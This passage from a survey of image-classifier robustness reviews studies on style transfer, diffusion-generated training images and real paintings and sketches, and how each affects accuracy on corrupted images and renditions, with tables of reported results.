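In *PRIME*, Modas, Rade and colleagues (2021) made a similar measurement on ImageNet photographs. Their method, also called PRIME, combines random filters, smooth warps and random colour changes. For each corrupted image, they measured the distance in another network's feature space to the nearest of 100 augmented versions of the same photograph. The average distance (in thousandths) was 17.48 for AugMix and 7.71 for PRIME, and PRIME was also more accurate on ImageNet-C (55.0% against 48.3%). Two methods are too few to establish a trend, but another of their results closely resembles the blur experiment. Random colour changes alone raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on noisy images from 27.3% to 67.4%, although the method never adds noise. Blending these colour changes with the original photograph can make the result look noisy.

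Recent work with style transfer again finds smaller gains on the dissimilar corruptions. *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) combined restyling with artificially generated photographs and randomly chosen standard operations. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, accuracy rose by 23.0 points on the old corruptions and 15.0 on the new ones. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the gains were 24.6 and 13.7 points. Accuracy on undamaged TinyImageNet images also rose by 11.1 points, so much of the 13.7-point gain may reflect a better classifier in general. The comparison on the new corruptions doesn't separate the effect of restyling from that of the other changes.

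Siedel and colleagues also compared the training images with the original photographs using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the mean and spread of two sets of images in a network's feature space. Restyling more of the generated images greatly increased this distance, but up to a point it also improved the classifier. On CIFAR-100, accuracy and robustness peaked with 40% to 50% of the generated images restyled. This is further evidence that a distance between whole distributions is a poor guide to an augmentation's value, although this comparison was with the training photographs, not the test corruptions.

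Even ImageNet-C's distortions are now familiar to models trained on web images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found pictures with similar blur, noise and compression in LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images. They designed six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures. The new distortions were less similar to LAION, with an FID of about 70 compared with 40 for ImageNet-C, and models were much less accurate on them. This comparison is weaker than the one with ImageNet-C-bar because the team made the strongest distortions so hard that people or a standard model could only guess. Training on the exact distortions raised one large model's accuracy on mosaics from 45.2% to 80.6%, which showed that the images were still recognisable.

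### From corruptions to renditions

None of these studies measured the distance from augmented photographs to sketches or paintings, and apparently no other published study has. It is therefore an inference that style augmentation helps with renditions for the same reason that overlaid copies help with blur.

The measure would also need changes to work on renditions. The difference in features between a corrupted image and its original shows what the corruption does, but the sketches in ImageNet-Sketch were not made by altering ImageNet photographs, so they have no originals to compare with. Researchers could instead compare the average features of sketches and photographs in each class, but differences in pose and background would affect the result. A network trained on photographs may also represent drawings badly, which would make its feature space less suitable for the comparison.

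The most closely related study examined real training images instead of augmentations. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) used CLIP's features to find the LAION image most similar to each test image. A CLIP model trained on LAION recognised 35% of the sketches that had no close counterpart in LAION and up to 69% of those with near-duplicates. Some of this difference may arise because typical sketches are both easier to recognise and more common on the web.

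The team therefore removed every training image that was closer to a test sketch than any ImageNet photograph was, about 8.3 million out of 201 million, and retrained the model. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell only from 50.21% to 44.78%. A model trained on ImageNet alone would be expected to reach about 14%, based on its accuracy on photographs. The nearest images therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage on sketches. This is hard to reconcile with a simple rule based on the nearest training image.

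Coverage in a broader sense could still explain much of the rest. The procedure removed dog sketches that closely matched a test sketch of a dog, but left many other drawings in the training set. As noted earlier, a CLIP model that saw only natural images did far worse on renditions. A network may learn enough about drawings from those of other objects, which a nearest-neighbour search would miss.

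Results on PACS, the benchmark of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, are also mixed. *Reappraising Domain Generalization in Neural Networks* (2021) reports that adding more real domains to the training set reduced its FID from the sketches and raised accuracy on them. The extra domains also made the training set more varied, so resemblance may not have been the cause. *Frustratingly Simple Domain Generalization via Image Stylization* (2020) found that restyling images with paintings worked about as well as exchanging styles between the training domains. This suggests that the exact source of the styles matters little, but with either method, the training domains usually included real renditions.

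Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, propose that closeness to the original photograph matters instead. In their theory, training on slightly altered images leads to a solution that small changes in the network's weights barely affect, and such solutions work better on new kinds of images. They tested the random restyling method of Jackson and colleagues, which produces almost no images close to the originals. It raised the error on ImageNet-C from 69.37% to 75.52%, as their theory predicts. But it raised average accuracy on PACS from 79.8% to 83.7%, the best result of the five augmentations they compared. On OfficeHome, which combines photographs with art and clip art, it lowered accuracy from 68.2% to 64.5%. Closeness to the original therefore doesn't explain the gain on PACS, and the loss on OfficeHome shows that restyled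 images don't help with every collection that includes renditions.

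## Renditions generated by diffusion models

With a text-to-image model, researchers can generate sketches and paintings directly instead of relying on altered photographs to resemble them. The generated images should cover those styles well, so classifiers trained on them should improve on renditions. Those gains would be harder to interpret, because the generator learned its styles from real drawings and paintings.

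### From a caption to a labelled picture

The visual anagrams described earlier came from a diffusion model, which removes noise step by step under a text description, or prompt. During training, the program mixes a picture $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number $t$ rises. A network receives the noisy picture and its caption, and training reduces the squared error of its guess at $\epsilon$. Stable Diffusion, the generator in most of these experiments, works on a compressed version of the picture. It learned from the captioned web images in LAION.

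The prompt also supplies the label. An image generated from a prompt for a sketch of a goldfish is labelled "goldfish" in the training set, whatever it shows, so the label can be wrong. In *Fake it till you make it*, Sariyildiz, Alahari and colleagues (2022) asked for a "papillon", which is a dog breed in ImageNet, and got butterflies.

A diffusion model can also edit a given photograph. A common method, SDEdit, adds noise to the photograph up to a chosen step and then removes it under the guidance of a prompt. Adding more noise makes the edit stronger. When $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.81, the photograph has a weight of 0.9 and the noise 0.44, so the outline mostly survives and little more than the surface changes. When $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.01, the photograph has a weight of only 0.1, and the model has to generate most of the picture. A weak edit therefore resembles style transfer, while a strong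 one is close to generating from the prompt alone and can introduce shapes that the model learned from artists' work.

### Twenty photographs per class

*Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent systematic test. One of its experiments uses DomainNet, a benchmark with 345 classes in six domains: photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and "quickdraw", a set of very simple line drawings. The classifier had 20 photographs per class and no real images from the other five domains. The prompts named the target domain, as in "a sketch image of a" followed by the class.

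All five methods in the comparison start from the training photographs:

- Real Guidance edits each photograph with SDEdit and an unmodified Stable Diffusion.
- GIF does the same but adjusts the noisy starting point, so that the results vary more while CLIP still recognises the class.
- Diff-Aug first fine-tunes the generator on the training photographs.
- Diff-Mix uses the same fine-tuned generator but starts from a photograph of a different class, so a picture of a dog may begin as a photograph of a boat.
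- DiffuseMix uses a generator that follows editing instructions, joins part of the edited picture to the rest of the original, and blends in a fractal.

The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Method | Photographs | Clip art | Infographics | Paintings | Quickdraw | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No generated images | 24.52 | 6.43 | 1.59 | 6.03 | 0.78 | 2.28 |
| DiffuseMix | 32.43 | 10.49 | 3.04 | 10.72 | 1.07 | 5.45 |
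| Real Guidance | 42.14 | 22.38 | 5.85 | 17.04 | 3.21 | 11.36 |
| GIF | 46.81 | 26.75 | 7.30 | 22.32 | 5.09 | 18.49 |
| Diff-Aug | 48.93 | 26.93 | 8.14 | 20.72 | 3.91 | 14.81 |
| Diff-Mix | 49.68 | 31.59 | 11.01 | 24.67 | 4.99 | 24.90 |

Accuracy on photographs doubled, so some of the improvement on renditions must come from giving a badly undertrained classifier more training images. But accuracy on renditions rose by a much larger factor. As a share of accuracy on photographs, accuracy on sketches rose from 9% without generated images to 50% with Diff-Mix, accuracy on paintings from 25% to 50%, and accuracy on clip art from 26% to 64%.

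Diff-Mix and Diff-Aug use the same generator, but they differ by ten points on sketches and by less than a point on photographs. Li and colleagues credit Diff-Mix's general success to its varied compositions, such as land animals in the ocean. Another possible reason is that a generator starting from a photograph of a boat has to draw a dog's outline itself, and may draw it more as an artist would. DiffuseMix, which leaves part of the original photograph in every picture, gained least on sketches, though it also gained least on photographs.

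Every method did poorly on quickdraw. The best score was 5.09%, compared with about 0.3% for guessing. The team says this is because the generator can't produce anything close to such crude drawings. If synthetic renditions only cover new styles, we would expect them to help little with a style the generator can't produce. However, hasty drawings also omit and distort parts of the object, so a classifier that had learned accurate shapes from photographs might do badly on them too.

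### Were the target domains unseen?

Li and colleagues conclude that the augmentation can help a classifier with new domains "even when the target-domain data are completely unseen during training". This is true of the classifier, which had no real sketches or paintings to learn from, but not of the whole procedure, because Stable Diffusion had trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images in many styles. The team itself suggests that the classifier improved most on clip art, paintings and sketches because the generator had already learned those styles well.

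Captioned drawings are also, in effect, labelled drawings, and the experimenters added their own knowledge by naming the test domains in the prompts. The method is just as useful to someone who needs a sketch classifier and has no sketches. But the result shows what a classifier can learn about sketches indirectly, through the generator and the prompts, and it is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle a style that neither the generator nor the experimenters knew.

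The experiment also has no comparison with images generated from prompts that leave out the domain, or with augmentation that doesn't use art, such as random filters. Both comparisons would help explain the gains, and an older study of ImageNet classes includes versions of them.

### Changing one word in the prompt

In *Leaving Reality to Imagination*, Bansal and Grover (2023) trained convolutional networks on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and an equal number of images from another source. In their main method, they generated these other images with Stable Diffusion, using 80 prompt templates that OpenAI had written for testing CLIP. Many of the templates describe photographs, but others describe a drawing, a sculpture, a tattoo, graffiti or embroidery. The table gives accuracies averaged over three networks. The ImageNet-R column covers only the 19 of the 100 classes that are also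 in ImageNet-R.

| Images added to the photographs | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 28.6 | 49.8 |
| From a generator trained on ImageNet alone | 86.7 | 27.9 | 55.0 |
| Stable Diffusion, "a photo of a …" | 87.4 | 35.7 | 59.5 |
| Stable Diffusion, "a rendition of a …" | 87.4 | 46.3 | 67.8 |
| Stable Diffusion, 80 templates | 86.8 | 48.4 | 71.2 |
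| DeepAugment | 86.7 | 45.2 | 67.2 |

Replacing "photo" with "rendition" in the prompts raised accuracy by 10.6 points on sketches and 8.3 points on ImageNet-R. The generator, the number of images and the accuracy on photographs were the same, so better training in general can't explain the gain. It must come from how the added images depict their objects. Coverage of new styles explains it directly, but texture invariance is also possible, since renditions show each class with many unusual surfaces.

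Even prompting with the word "photo" raised accuracy on sketches by seven points. The extra data probably doesn't explain this gain, because adding just as many images from the generator trained on ImageNet alone slightly lowered accuracy on sketches. Stable Diffusion may sometimes produce something closer to an illustration when asked for a photograph, or its photographs may have an artificial finish that makes texture a less reliable cue.

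DeepAugment's results are hard to reconcile with the coverage explanation, that a classifier needs to see drawings to recognise them. Its images include no art, yet training on them achieved more than four-fifths of the gain of the 80 templates on both sets of renditions. Training on generated drawings, tattoos and sculptures gained only three or four points more than training on photographs distorted by a damaged network.

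### A generator that forgets its art

Bansal and Grover repeated the main experiment with all 1,000 classes and 1.3 million generated images. They also generated a second set of the same size with a copy of Stable Diffusion that they had fine-tuned on the ImageNet photographs, which made its output more like those photographs. The classifier was a ResNeXt-50.

| Training images | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ImageNet-R (%) |
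|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 78.4 | 25.0 | 42.2 |
| Generated | 32.4 | 21.6 | 37.4 |
| Photographs and generated | 78.4 | 40.1 | 56.2 |
| Photographs and generated, after fine-tuning | 78.0 | 28.2 | 41.5 |

The original generator added about 15 points on sketches and 14 on ImageNet-R. Fine-tuning it for one pass through ImageNet reduced these gains to about three points on sketches and slightly below zero on ImageNet-R. The fine-tuned generator still produced new images of every class, so novelty alone doesn't explain the original gains. It presumably produced far fewer renditions.

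In the second row, a classifier trained only on the generated images recognised fewer real sketches than one trained only on photographs, even though the generated images include sketches. A classifier evidently learns something about the classes from photographs that it doesn't learn from these generated images, and it can apply this to sketches once it has learned how sketches look.

Bansal and Grover also measured how closely the training images resemble the test sets by calculating the FID for each class and averaging the results.

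| Test set | Distance from photographs | Distance from generated images | Gain in effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 248 | 210 | 14.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 225 | 190 | 16.7 |
| ImageNetV2 | 179 | 223 | 0.5 |
| ObjectNet | 224 | 255 | 2.3 |

The gains are large where the generated images are closer to the test set than the photographs are, and small where they are further away. Four test sets are too few to establish a rule, and two of them contain renditions, which differ from photographs in many ways besides their distance. The pattern is still the one that coverage predicts. (The gains are averages over five networks trained on photographs and generated images together.)

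### Training without any photographs

Sariyildiz and colleagues had replaced ImageNet altogether, training a ResNet-50 from scratch on generated images only. Their simplest prompt was the class name. Adding the definition that ImageNet takes from WordNet, a database of English words, resolved the confusion between papillons, a dog breed, and butterflies.

| Classes | Training images | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ImageNet-R (%) |
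|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Photographs | 87.4 | 39.1 | 58.4 |
| 100 | Generated from names | 63.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 |
| 100 | Generated from names and definitions | 64.8 | 33.8 | 51.4 |
| 100 | The same, 50 times as many | 73.3 | 42.0 | 59.4 |
| 1,000 | Photographs | 76.1 | 24.1 | 36.2 |
| 1,000 | Generated from names and definitions | 42.9 | 16.6 | 26.3 |

With 100 classes, the network trained on images generated from class names was 24 points worse than the ordinary network on photographs but better on both sets of renditions. The prompts did not specify art, but the team noticed that a class name alone often produced it. For example, "pirate ship" gave cartoons, while adding the definition gave more natural pictures.

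Adding definitions to the prompts also reduced accuracy by 8 points on sketches and nearly 13 on ImageNet-R, while slightly raising it on photographs. So the network trained on fewer illustrations was worse at recognising renditions. Bansal and Grover got the same effect by changing a word, but here the illustrations were unintended.

With 1,000 classes, classifiers trained on photographs outperformed those trained on generated images on renditions too. Having more very similar classes probably contributed, since a generator that confuses two breeds of terrier produces wrongly labeled images. But the prompts in this comparison included class definitions, and with definitions, generated images had already done worse than photographs at 100 classes when the training sets were the same size. The result may therefore underestimate how well images generated from class names alone would work with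 all 1,000 classes.

Variety among the generated pictures also mattered. Stable Diffusion has a setting for how closely a picture must follow its prompt, and at the usual value of 7.5 the pictures of a class look much alike. With prompts that gave only the class name, lowering the setting to 2.0 raised accuracy from 29.9% to 41.8% on sketches and from 43.1% to 63.5% on photographs. Since accuracy rose more on photographs than on sketches, the improvement has little to do with style.

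### Generated images against the generator's own sources

If the generator only passes on what it learned from real images, a classifier might do better to learn from those images directly. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*. They point out that earlier studies had often compared generated images of the relevant classes with real images of all kinds, which made it impossible to tell whether any improvement came from the generator or from selecting relevant images.

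Their control uses LAION-2B, the part of LAION that Stable Diffusion was trained on. For each class in a test, they generated images from captions written by a language model for one training set, and retrieved real images from LAION-2B for another. They retrieved images by searching for captions that contained the class name, or for images and captions that CLIP scored as similar to it. They removed copies of test images and kept the 30% of each class that best matched its name according to CLIP. Then they fine-tuned the same CLIP model on each set separately.

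They ran the comparison on ImageNet, textures, aircraft, cars and flowers. With equal numbers of images, the retrieved images matched or beat the generated ones on every task. The largest difference was on aircraft, where they tested the model by training a simple classifier on its internal features, using the benchmark's own labelled photographs. The model scored 64.9% before training on either set, 68.7% after training on 139,000 generated images, and 82.7% after training on 139,000 retrieved ones. It took 500,000 generated images to match 15,000 retrieved ones. On ImageNet, generated images sometimes made the model worse at matching pictures to written class names.

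Adding generated images of aircraft to the full retrieved set didn't help either. Accuracy was lower than with the retrieved images alone.

Geng and colleagues found two reasons for the gap. Generated aircraft often had the wrong number of engines or wheels, and generated images in general had small blurs and other traces of the generator. To separate these causes, they passed the retrieved photographs through SDEdit, which adds the traces but keeps most of the content at moderate strength. Any amount of editing lowered accuracy on aircraft, but accuracy on ImageNet barely changed below a strength of 0.5. Even at that strength, the edited photographs were better training images than fully generated ones, so wrong content must account for part of the gap.

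All five test sets consist of photographs, and the team left robustness to future work, so the control has not been run on renditions, where it would matter most for the question of coverage. One could retrieve LAION images whose captions contain both "sketch" and a class name, add them to the ImageNet photographs, and compare the result with Bansal and Grover's 15-point gain from generated images. If retrieved sketches did as well or better, the generator would be only a convenient substitute for real drawings. The results on photographs make this likely but don't settle it, because details such as engine counts matter less in a cartoon and the traces of the generator did little harm on ImageNet's broad classes.

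Another limitation is that the starting model, CLIP, had already been trained on LAION-2B, which includes the retrieved images. A network trained only on ImageNet might respond differently. Geng and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Burg and colleagues that trained ordinary ResNets from scratch. In that comparison, retrieved images worked better than generated ones when labelled photographs were scarce, and the two worked equally well on the full ImageNet.

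In principle, a generator can't contain more information about the world than its training images and captions, but it can combine that information in new ways. ImageNet-R's creators found radiators scarce in art, but a generator trained on photographs of radiators and embroidered cushions might produce an embroidered radiator. Geng and colleagues expect generated images to be most valuable for such missing combinations. These renditions would add to coverage, since nobody could retrieve them from the generator's training collection.

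### Would better generators change the result?

Most of these experiments used versions of Stable Diffusion from 2022, whose flaws are easy to see. In the 2026 evaluation, Li and colleagues repeated some of their tests with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5. On Caltech-101, a set of photographs of everyday objects, editing with the old version gave 65.38% and with version 3.5 gave 65.44%. With ten photographs of each bird species, the newest version did much worse after fine-tuning (58.13% against 71.71%). Its pictures looked better but lost details such as feather colour. All these tests used photographs, and newer generators may well draw more convincing sketches.

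Real photographs were also far more useful per image than generated ones. A classifier trained on every Caltech-101 training photograph, without augmentation, reached 54.33% accuracy. One trained on a fifth of the photographs, plus 20 generated images per photograph, reached 49.58%, although its training set was about four times as large.

Generated images may also be too alike. In *Let Synthetic Data Shine*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) plotted the features of generated and real street scenes and found that the generated scenes formed tight clusters that missed much of the real range. When they added generated fog and rain to an object detector's training images, its performance in real fog and rain did not improve significantly and sometimes fell. To fill the gaps between clusters, they separate the features that domains share from those that vary with style and blend the features of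 real and generated images.

The finding may not carry over to renditions. A generator can get wrong how real fog changes with distance, but sketches have no such physics. In Bansal and Grover's study, the generated set with the least variety within each class was also one of the two best on renditions. It was made by redrawing the training photographs under a prompt, and its images still showed the right object in 85% of people's judgements. The figure was 54% for the most varied set, which barely helped on ImageNet-R, since variety is of little use when the images no longer show the right object.

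### Painting over generated images

If generated images have reasonable shapes but unconvincing surfaces, style transfer might help by replacing the surfaces. This idea motivated the December 2025 study by Siedel and colleagues, whose gains on unfamiliar corruptions are described in the previous section. They restyled both real and generated images with AdaIN and 1,000 paintings, and used TrivialAugment to apply randomly chosen standard augmentations. The table gives accuracy on degraded photographs, not on renditions.

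| Training | CIFAR-100-C (%) | TinyImageNet-C (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.84 | 24.61 |
| Generated images | 51.96 | 33.74 |
| Restyling | 62.27 | 34.82 |
| Generated images and restyling | 63.69 | 39.23 |
| TrivialAugment | 65.87 | 39.40 |
| TrivialAugment and generated images | 67.10 | 45.57 |
| TrivialAugment and restyling | 70.10 | 44.41 |
| All three | 71.56 | 48.00 |

On CIFAR-100, restyling produced most of the improvement, and generated images added between one and three points. On TinyImageNet, generated images added up to nine points. The difference may arise because the generator used for TinyImageNet was trained on the much larger ImageNet, so its images carried information from photographs that the classifier's own training set lacked.

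The method reached 93.54% on CIFAR-10-C, 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C and 50.15% on TinyImageNet-C with longer training and, for the two CIFAR sets, some added noise and erased patches. The best earlier method, NoisyMix, reached 92.8%, 72.78% and 41.31%.

Siedel and colleagues interpret this as classifiers learning from the good shapes in synthetic images once restyling replaces the flawed textures. In support, they found that the best share of images to restyle on the CIFAR datasets was higher for generated images than for real ones. But they didn't measure shape bias or test whole-shape processing, and restyling real photographs also helps.

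Their generators had learned only from ordinary photographs, so any artistic style in the training set came from the 1,000 paintings. Testing the same classifiers on sketches would show whether restyled synthetic photographs can replace drawings made by a generator that has already learned from labelled art.

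## Stylized photographs compared with real paintings and drawings

Style transfer applies much the same brushstrokes across a whole picture, for example to both a giraffe and the trees behind it. A painter may draw the giraffe carefully and reduce the trees to a few green smears. The painter also chooses the pose, light and setting. If such choices help a network learn, real paintings should be better training images than stylized photographs.

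Lin, van Zuijlen and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Style Transfer and Paintings Do For Model Robustness?*, compared stylized photographs with real paintings as training data. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, using either PACS or Materials, their own collection of 120,000 photographs and paintings of ten materials, such as wood, glass and skin. They added stylized copies, an equal number of real paintings, or both to the training photographs. They made the copies with SACL, a style transfer method that trains a separate model for each artist. Paintings had their own output layer, so the network could share features between paintings and photographs without classifying both by the same rule.

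All the test images were photographs. Some had the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C, and others were uncorrupted and came from new sources, with different viewpoints and lighting. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Training images | PACS, degraded | PACS, new sources | Materials, degraded | Materials, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.16 | 82.57 | 54.73 | 41.33 |
| With stylized copies | 87.27 | 77.43 | 62.67 | 34.54 |
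| With paintings | 79.65 | 85.43 | 57.92 | 43.92 |
| With both | 87.31 | 83.52 | 61.47 | 41.50 |

Stylized copies raised accuracy on degraded photographs much more than paintings did, but they lowered it by five to seven points on photographs from new sources. Paintings raised accuracy by about three points on both kinds of photograph.

Lin and colleagues attribute the loss to repetition. A stylized copy has the same viewpoint and lighting as its original, so the network trains on each scene twice and may learn its accidental features too well. They think paintings help because artists emphasise the main object, which teaches the network to rely less on the background. But paintings also add new scenes, and the table includes no network trained on extra photographs instead. The PACS test also has only 350 photographs, and the network trained with paintings classified ten more of them correctly.

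Jackson and colleagues found that restyling helped networks recognise office objects photographed with a different camera. Their method can give a photograph a new style each time it is used in training, while Lin and colleagues restyled each photograph only once. This may explain the different results. Texture is important for recognising materials, which could explain the loss on Materials but not the one on PACS.

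### Paintings, sketches and doodles as training images

The team also replaced some of the photographs with art, keeping the total number of images the same. Replacing half of 1,500 PACS photographs with paintings raised accuracy on degraded photographs from 76.16% to 79.41%. Extra scenes can't explain that gain, since the photographs removed also showed different scenes. Cartoons lowered accuracy slightly, to 75.38%, and sketches lowered it to 73.85%.

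On DomainNet, replacing a quarter of 120,000 photographs with paintings raised accuracy on degraded photographs by 2.4 points. Sketches raised it by 1.0 points and clip art by 0.4, while Quickdraw, a set of very simple line drawings, lowered it by 0.7 and infographics by 2.0. DomainNet's sketches have more shading and detail than the bare line drawings in PACS, which may be why they helped. Pictures apparently need some realistic detail to help a classifier recognise photographs.

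### Where the stylized gains came from

Lin and colleagues took styles from photographs instead of art and applied them to other photographs, using AdaIN and two other methods. On the Materials dataset, these styles improved accuracy on degraded photographs about as much as painting styles did, or more. On the much smaller PACS dataset, they also helped, though generally less than paintings. When each style had to come from a photograph of the same class, the gains shrank for two of the three methods. They conclude that styles need to differ from the photographs they are applied to, which fits Eisenhardt and colleagues' finding that a large pool of styles matters most.

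Much of SACL's benefit on noisy photographs came from patterns in its images that are too faint and fine to see. Lin and colleagues removed these patterns with a filter that leaves the pictures looking the same, then retrained the networks.

| Training images | Materials, noisy photographs (%) | PACS, noisy photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 43.70 | 62.64 |
| With stylized copies | 61.87 | 85.98 |
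| With filtered stylized copies | 45.82 | 77.55 |

Filtering removed nearly nine-tenths of the gain on Materials and about a third of it on PACS, but hardly changed the results for blur, weather and digital damage. The network had apparently learned to cope with noise by training on images that contained something similar. This coverage was accidental, and neither shape nor a visible artistic style explains the network's tolerance of noise.

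The team says that real paintings help with noise mainly through visible features. That is true on PACS, where filtering the paintings did no harm, but on Materials filtering removed about four-fifths of the paintings' smaller gain.

Lin and colleagues' results show that networks learn different things from stylized photographs than from paintings. Lin and colleagues did not test their networks on renditions, so the results do not show which kind of image would help a network more with a sketch.

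### Counting the renditions in web images

CLIP, which learns from captioned web images, provides a baseline for performance on real renditions. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* sorted LAION-200M, a version of LAION without near-duplicates, to find out how much of CLIP's performance comes from renditions in its training data.

One researcher labelled 19,000 of the images by hand, judging them mainly by texture. Images with fine, realistic texture counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture as renditions. Mixed cases, such as a tattoo on a clearly visible hand, counted as ambiguous. The team trained classifiers on 13,000 of these labels and set high confidence thresholds, so that 98% of the accepted images in a validation set were correctly classified. The classifiers accepted 57 million images as natural and 16 million as renditions, leaving out almost two-thirds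 of the collection.

The table shows the share of renditions under this strict setting and under the classifiers' default setting.

| Collection | Images | Renditions, strict (%) | Renditions, default (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M | 199.7 million | 7.90 | 13.86 |
| LAION-200M without close matches to test images | 187.5 million | 6.40 | 11.83 |
| ImageNet training set | 1.28 million | 0.40 | 1.18 |

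The strict figures are lower bounds, because the classifiers missed many renditions when set this way.

The second row helps explain why CLIP lost so little accuracy on sketches when Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the training images most similar to the test sketches. Even after they removed close matches to six test sets, at least 11 million renditions remained.

ImageNet's 0.4% is about 5,000 images. ResNet-50s trained on a version of ImageNet without likely renditions showed no significant difference on any test set. The few drawings in ImageNet therefore do little to explain how well ordinary networks recognise sketches.

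### Replacing photographs with renditions

The team then trained CLIP from scratch on the 57 million natural images, and again after replacing 13 or 16 million of them with renditions. They also removed from the test sets any images that belonged to the wrong domain, such as the photographs in ImageNet-R. The table gives average accuracies over five natural test sets and seven sets of renditions.

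| Training images (57 million in each case) | Natural images (%) | Renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 38.97 | 40.78 |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.58 | 42.07 |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 36.99 | 39.58 |

Replacing 13 million images more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point. The random sample did almost as well on renditions, although the team estimates that it contained only about 4.5 to 8 million renditions. The first few million may therefore help the most, but the random sample also had more ambiguous images, which could have contributed.

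More photographs did not make up for missing renditions. At every training set size tested, from 4 to 57 million images, training only on natural images gave about 40% of the accuracy of training on a random LAION sample of the same size on most of the rendition test sets. However, with more natural images in the training set, CLIP needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

These gains do not show how much CLIP learned from the shapes that artists draw. The labelling rules also count a photograph as a rendition if editing has removed much of its texture, so many images in Stylized-ImageNet would probably count too. Some of the 23-point gain may come from unfamiliar surfaces alone. The team also did not control which objects the images showed, so the renditions may have included the test classes more often than the photographs they replaced did.

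Fine-tuning can also reduce the benefits of varied training data. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports that fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet makes it worse on datasets that differ strongly from ImageNet.

### Learning to recognise sketches from other styles

Training on paintings or clip art may improve a classifier's accuracy on sketches, even if it never trains on sketches. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained small CLIP models on captioned ImageNet photographs and added DomainNet images in different styles, keeping the training sets about the same size. They tested the models on sketches of 15 classes, such as bananas, lions and saxophones, with all 345 DomainNet classes as possible answers.

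| Added to the natural images | Accuracy on sketches (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5 |
| Clip art, paintings, infographics and quickdraw | 30.1 |
| Those four styles and sketches of classes outside the 345 | 36.9 |
| Those four styles and sketches of DomainNet classes, including the 15 tested | 44.3 |

Adding the four other styles but no sketches raised accuracy by 10.6 points, over two-fifths of the difference between the first and last rows. An ordinary classifier trained on labels improved similarly, from 15.0% to 27.4%, so the effect does not depend on captions.

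Kempf and colleagues tested which styles helped by adding them one after another to a training set that already contained sketches of the other 330 classes. Clip art and paintings considerably improved accuracy on the 15 classes missing from the sketches. Infographics and quickdraw helped little or slightly reduced accuracy. When clip art was the test style instead, sketches helped most.

Superficial resemblance doesn't easily explain why paintings helped with sketches and Quickdraw did not. Quickdraw images are mostly grey line drawings, like many sketches, while paintings have colour and much more detail. A careful sketch of a lion may have more in common with a painted lion than with a doodle of one, because both show the face and mane in some detail. If so, coverage depends on whether two styles preserve the same useful features, which a general measure of visual similarity could miss.

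Kempf and colleagues found signs of this inside the network. For a given class, the network used a more distinct set of units for quickdraw images than for images in other styles. A model trained on quickdraw images of 330 classes recognised 50.7% of new quickdraw images from those classes, but only 1.7% from the 15 classes missing from its quickdraw training images. It had learned to recognise particular doodles without connecting them to the same objects in other styles.

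The other styles also helped little when quickdraw was the test style, raising accuracy from 0.8% to 4.8%. Since even real clip art, paintings and sketches barely helped, better generated images in those styles might not have raised the low quickdraw scores that Li and colleagues reported. When paintings were the test style, adding the other styles barely changed accuracy (34.1% before and 33.8% after), perhaps because many paintings are already fairly close to photographs.

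### When partial coverage backfires

Training on sketches of some classes did not help CLIP recognise sketches of other classes when all the classes were possible answers. With the four other styles in the training set, adding sketches of 330 classes lowered accuracy on sketches of the remaining 15 from 30.1% to 28.1%. Without the other styles, adding the sketches made almost no difference (19.5% and 19.2%).

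Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model tended to choose one of the 330 classes for any sketch, even a sketch of a lion, because every sketch in its training set showed one of those classes. To test this, they replaced those sketches with drawings from ImageNet-Sketch whose classes were not among the possible answers. Accuracy rose to 36.9%, almost seven points higher than with no sketches. A model can therefore learn about sketches from drawings of unrelated objects, as long as the training data does not lead it to associate the style with the wrong classes.

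Style augmentation may keep a classifier from using style as a shortcut for predicting the class. Stylized-ImageNet has painted versions of every class, so a painted surface doesn't indicate which class an image belongs to. Someone who generated sketches only for classes with few photographs could accidentally create the shortcut, because a classifier could learn to associate sketches with those classes.

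### Synthetic and real gains side by side

The table lists gains from synthetic and real renditions. Each row compares a network with its own baseline, but the networks, classes and test sets differ between studies.

| Added images | Network | Test images | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with painting styles | ResNet-50 | ImageNet-Sketch | 24.1 | 29.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | ResNet-50 | ImageNet-Sketch | 24.1 | 32.6 |
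| Images from Stable Diffusion | ResNeXt-50 | ImageNet-Sketch | 25.0 | 40.1 |
| Real renditions, no sketches | CLIP | DomainNet sketches, 15 classes | 19.5 | 30.1 |
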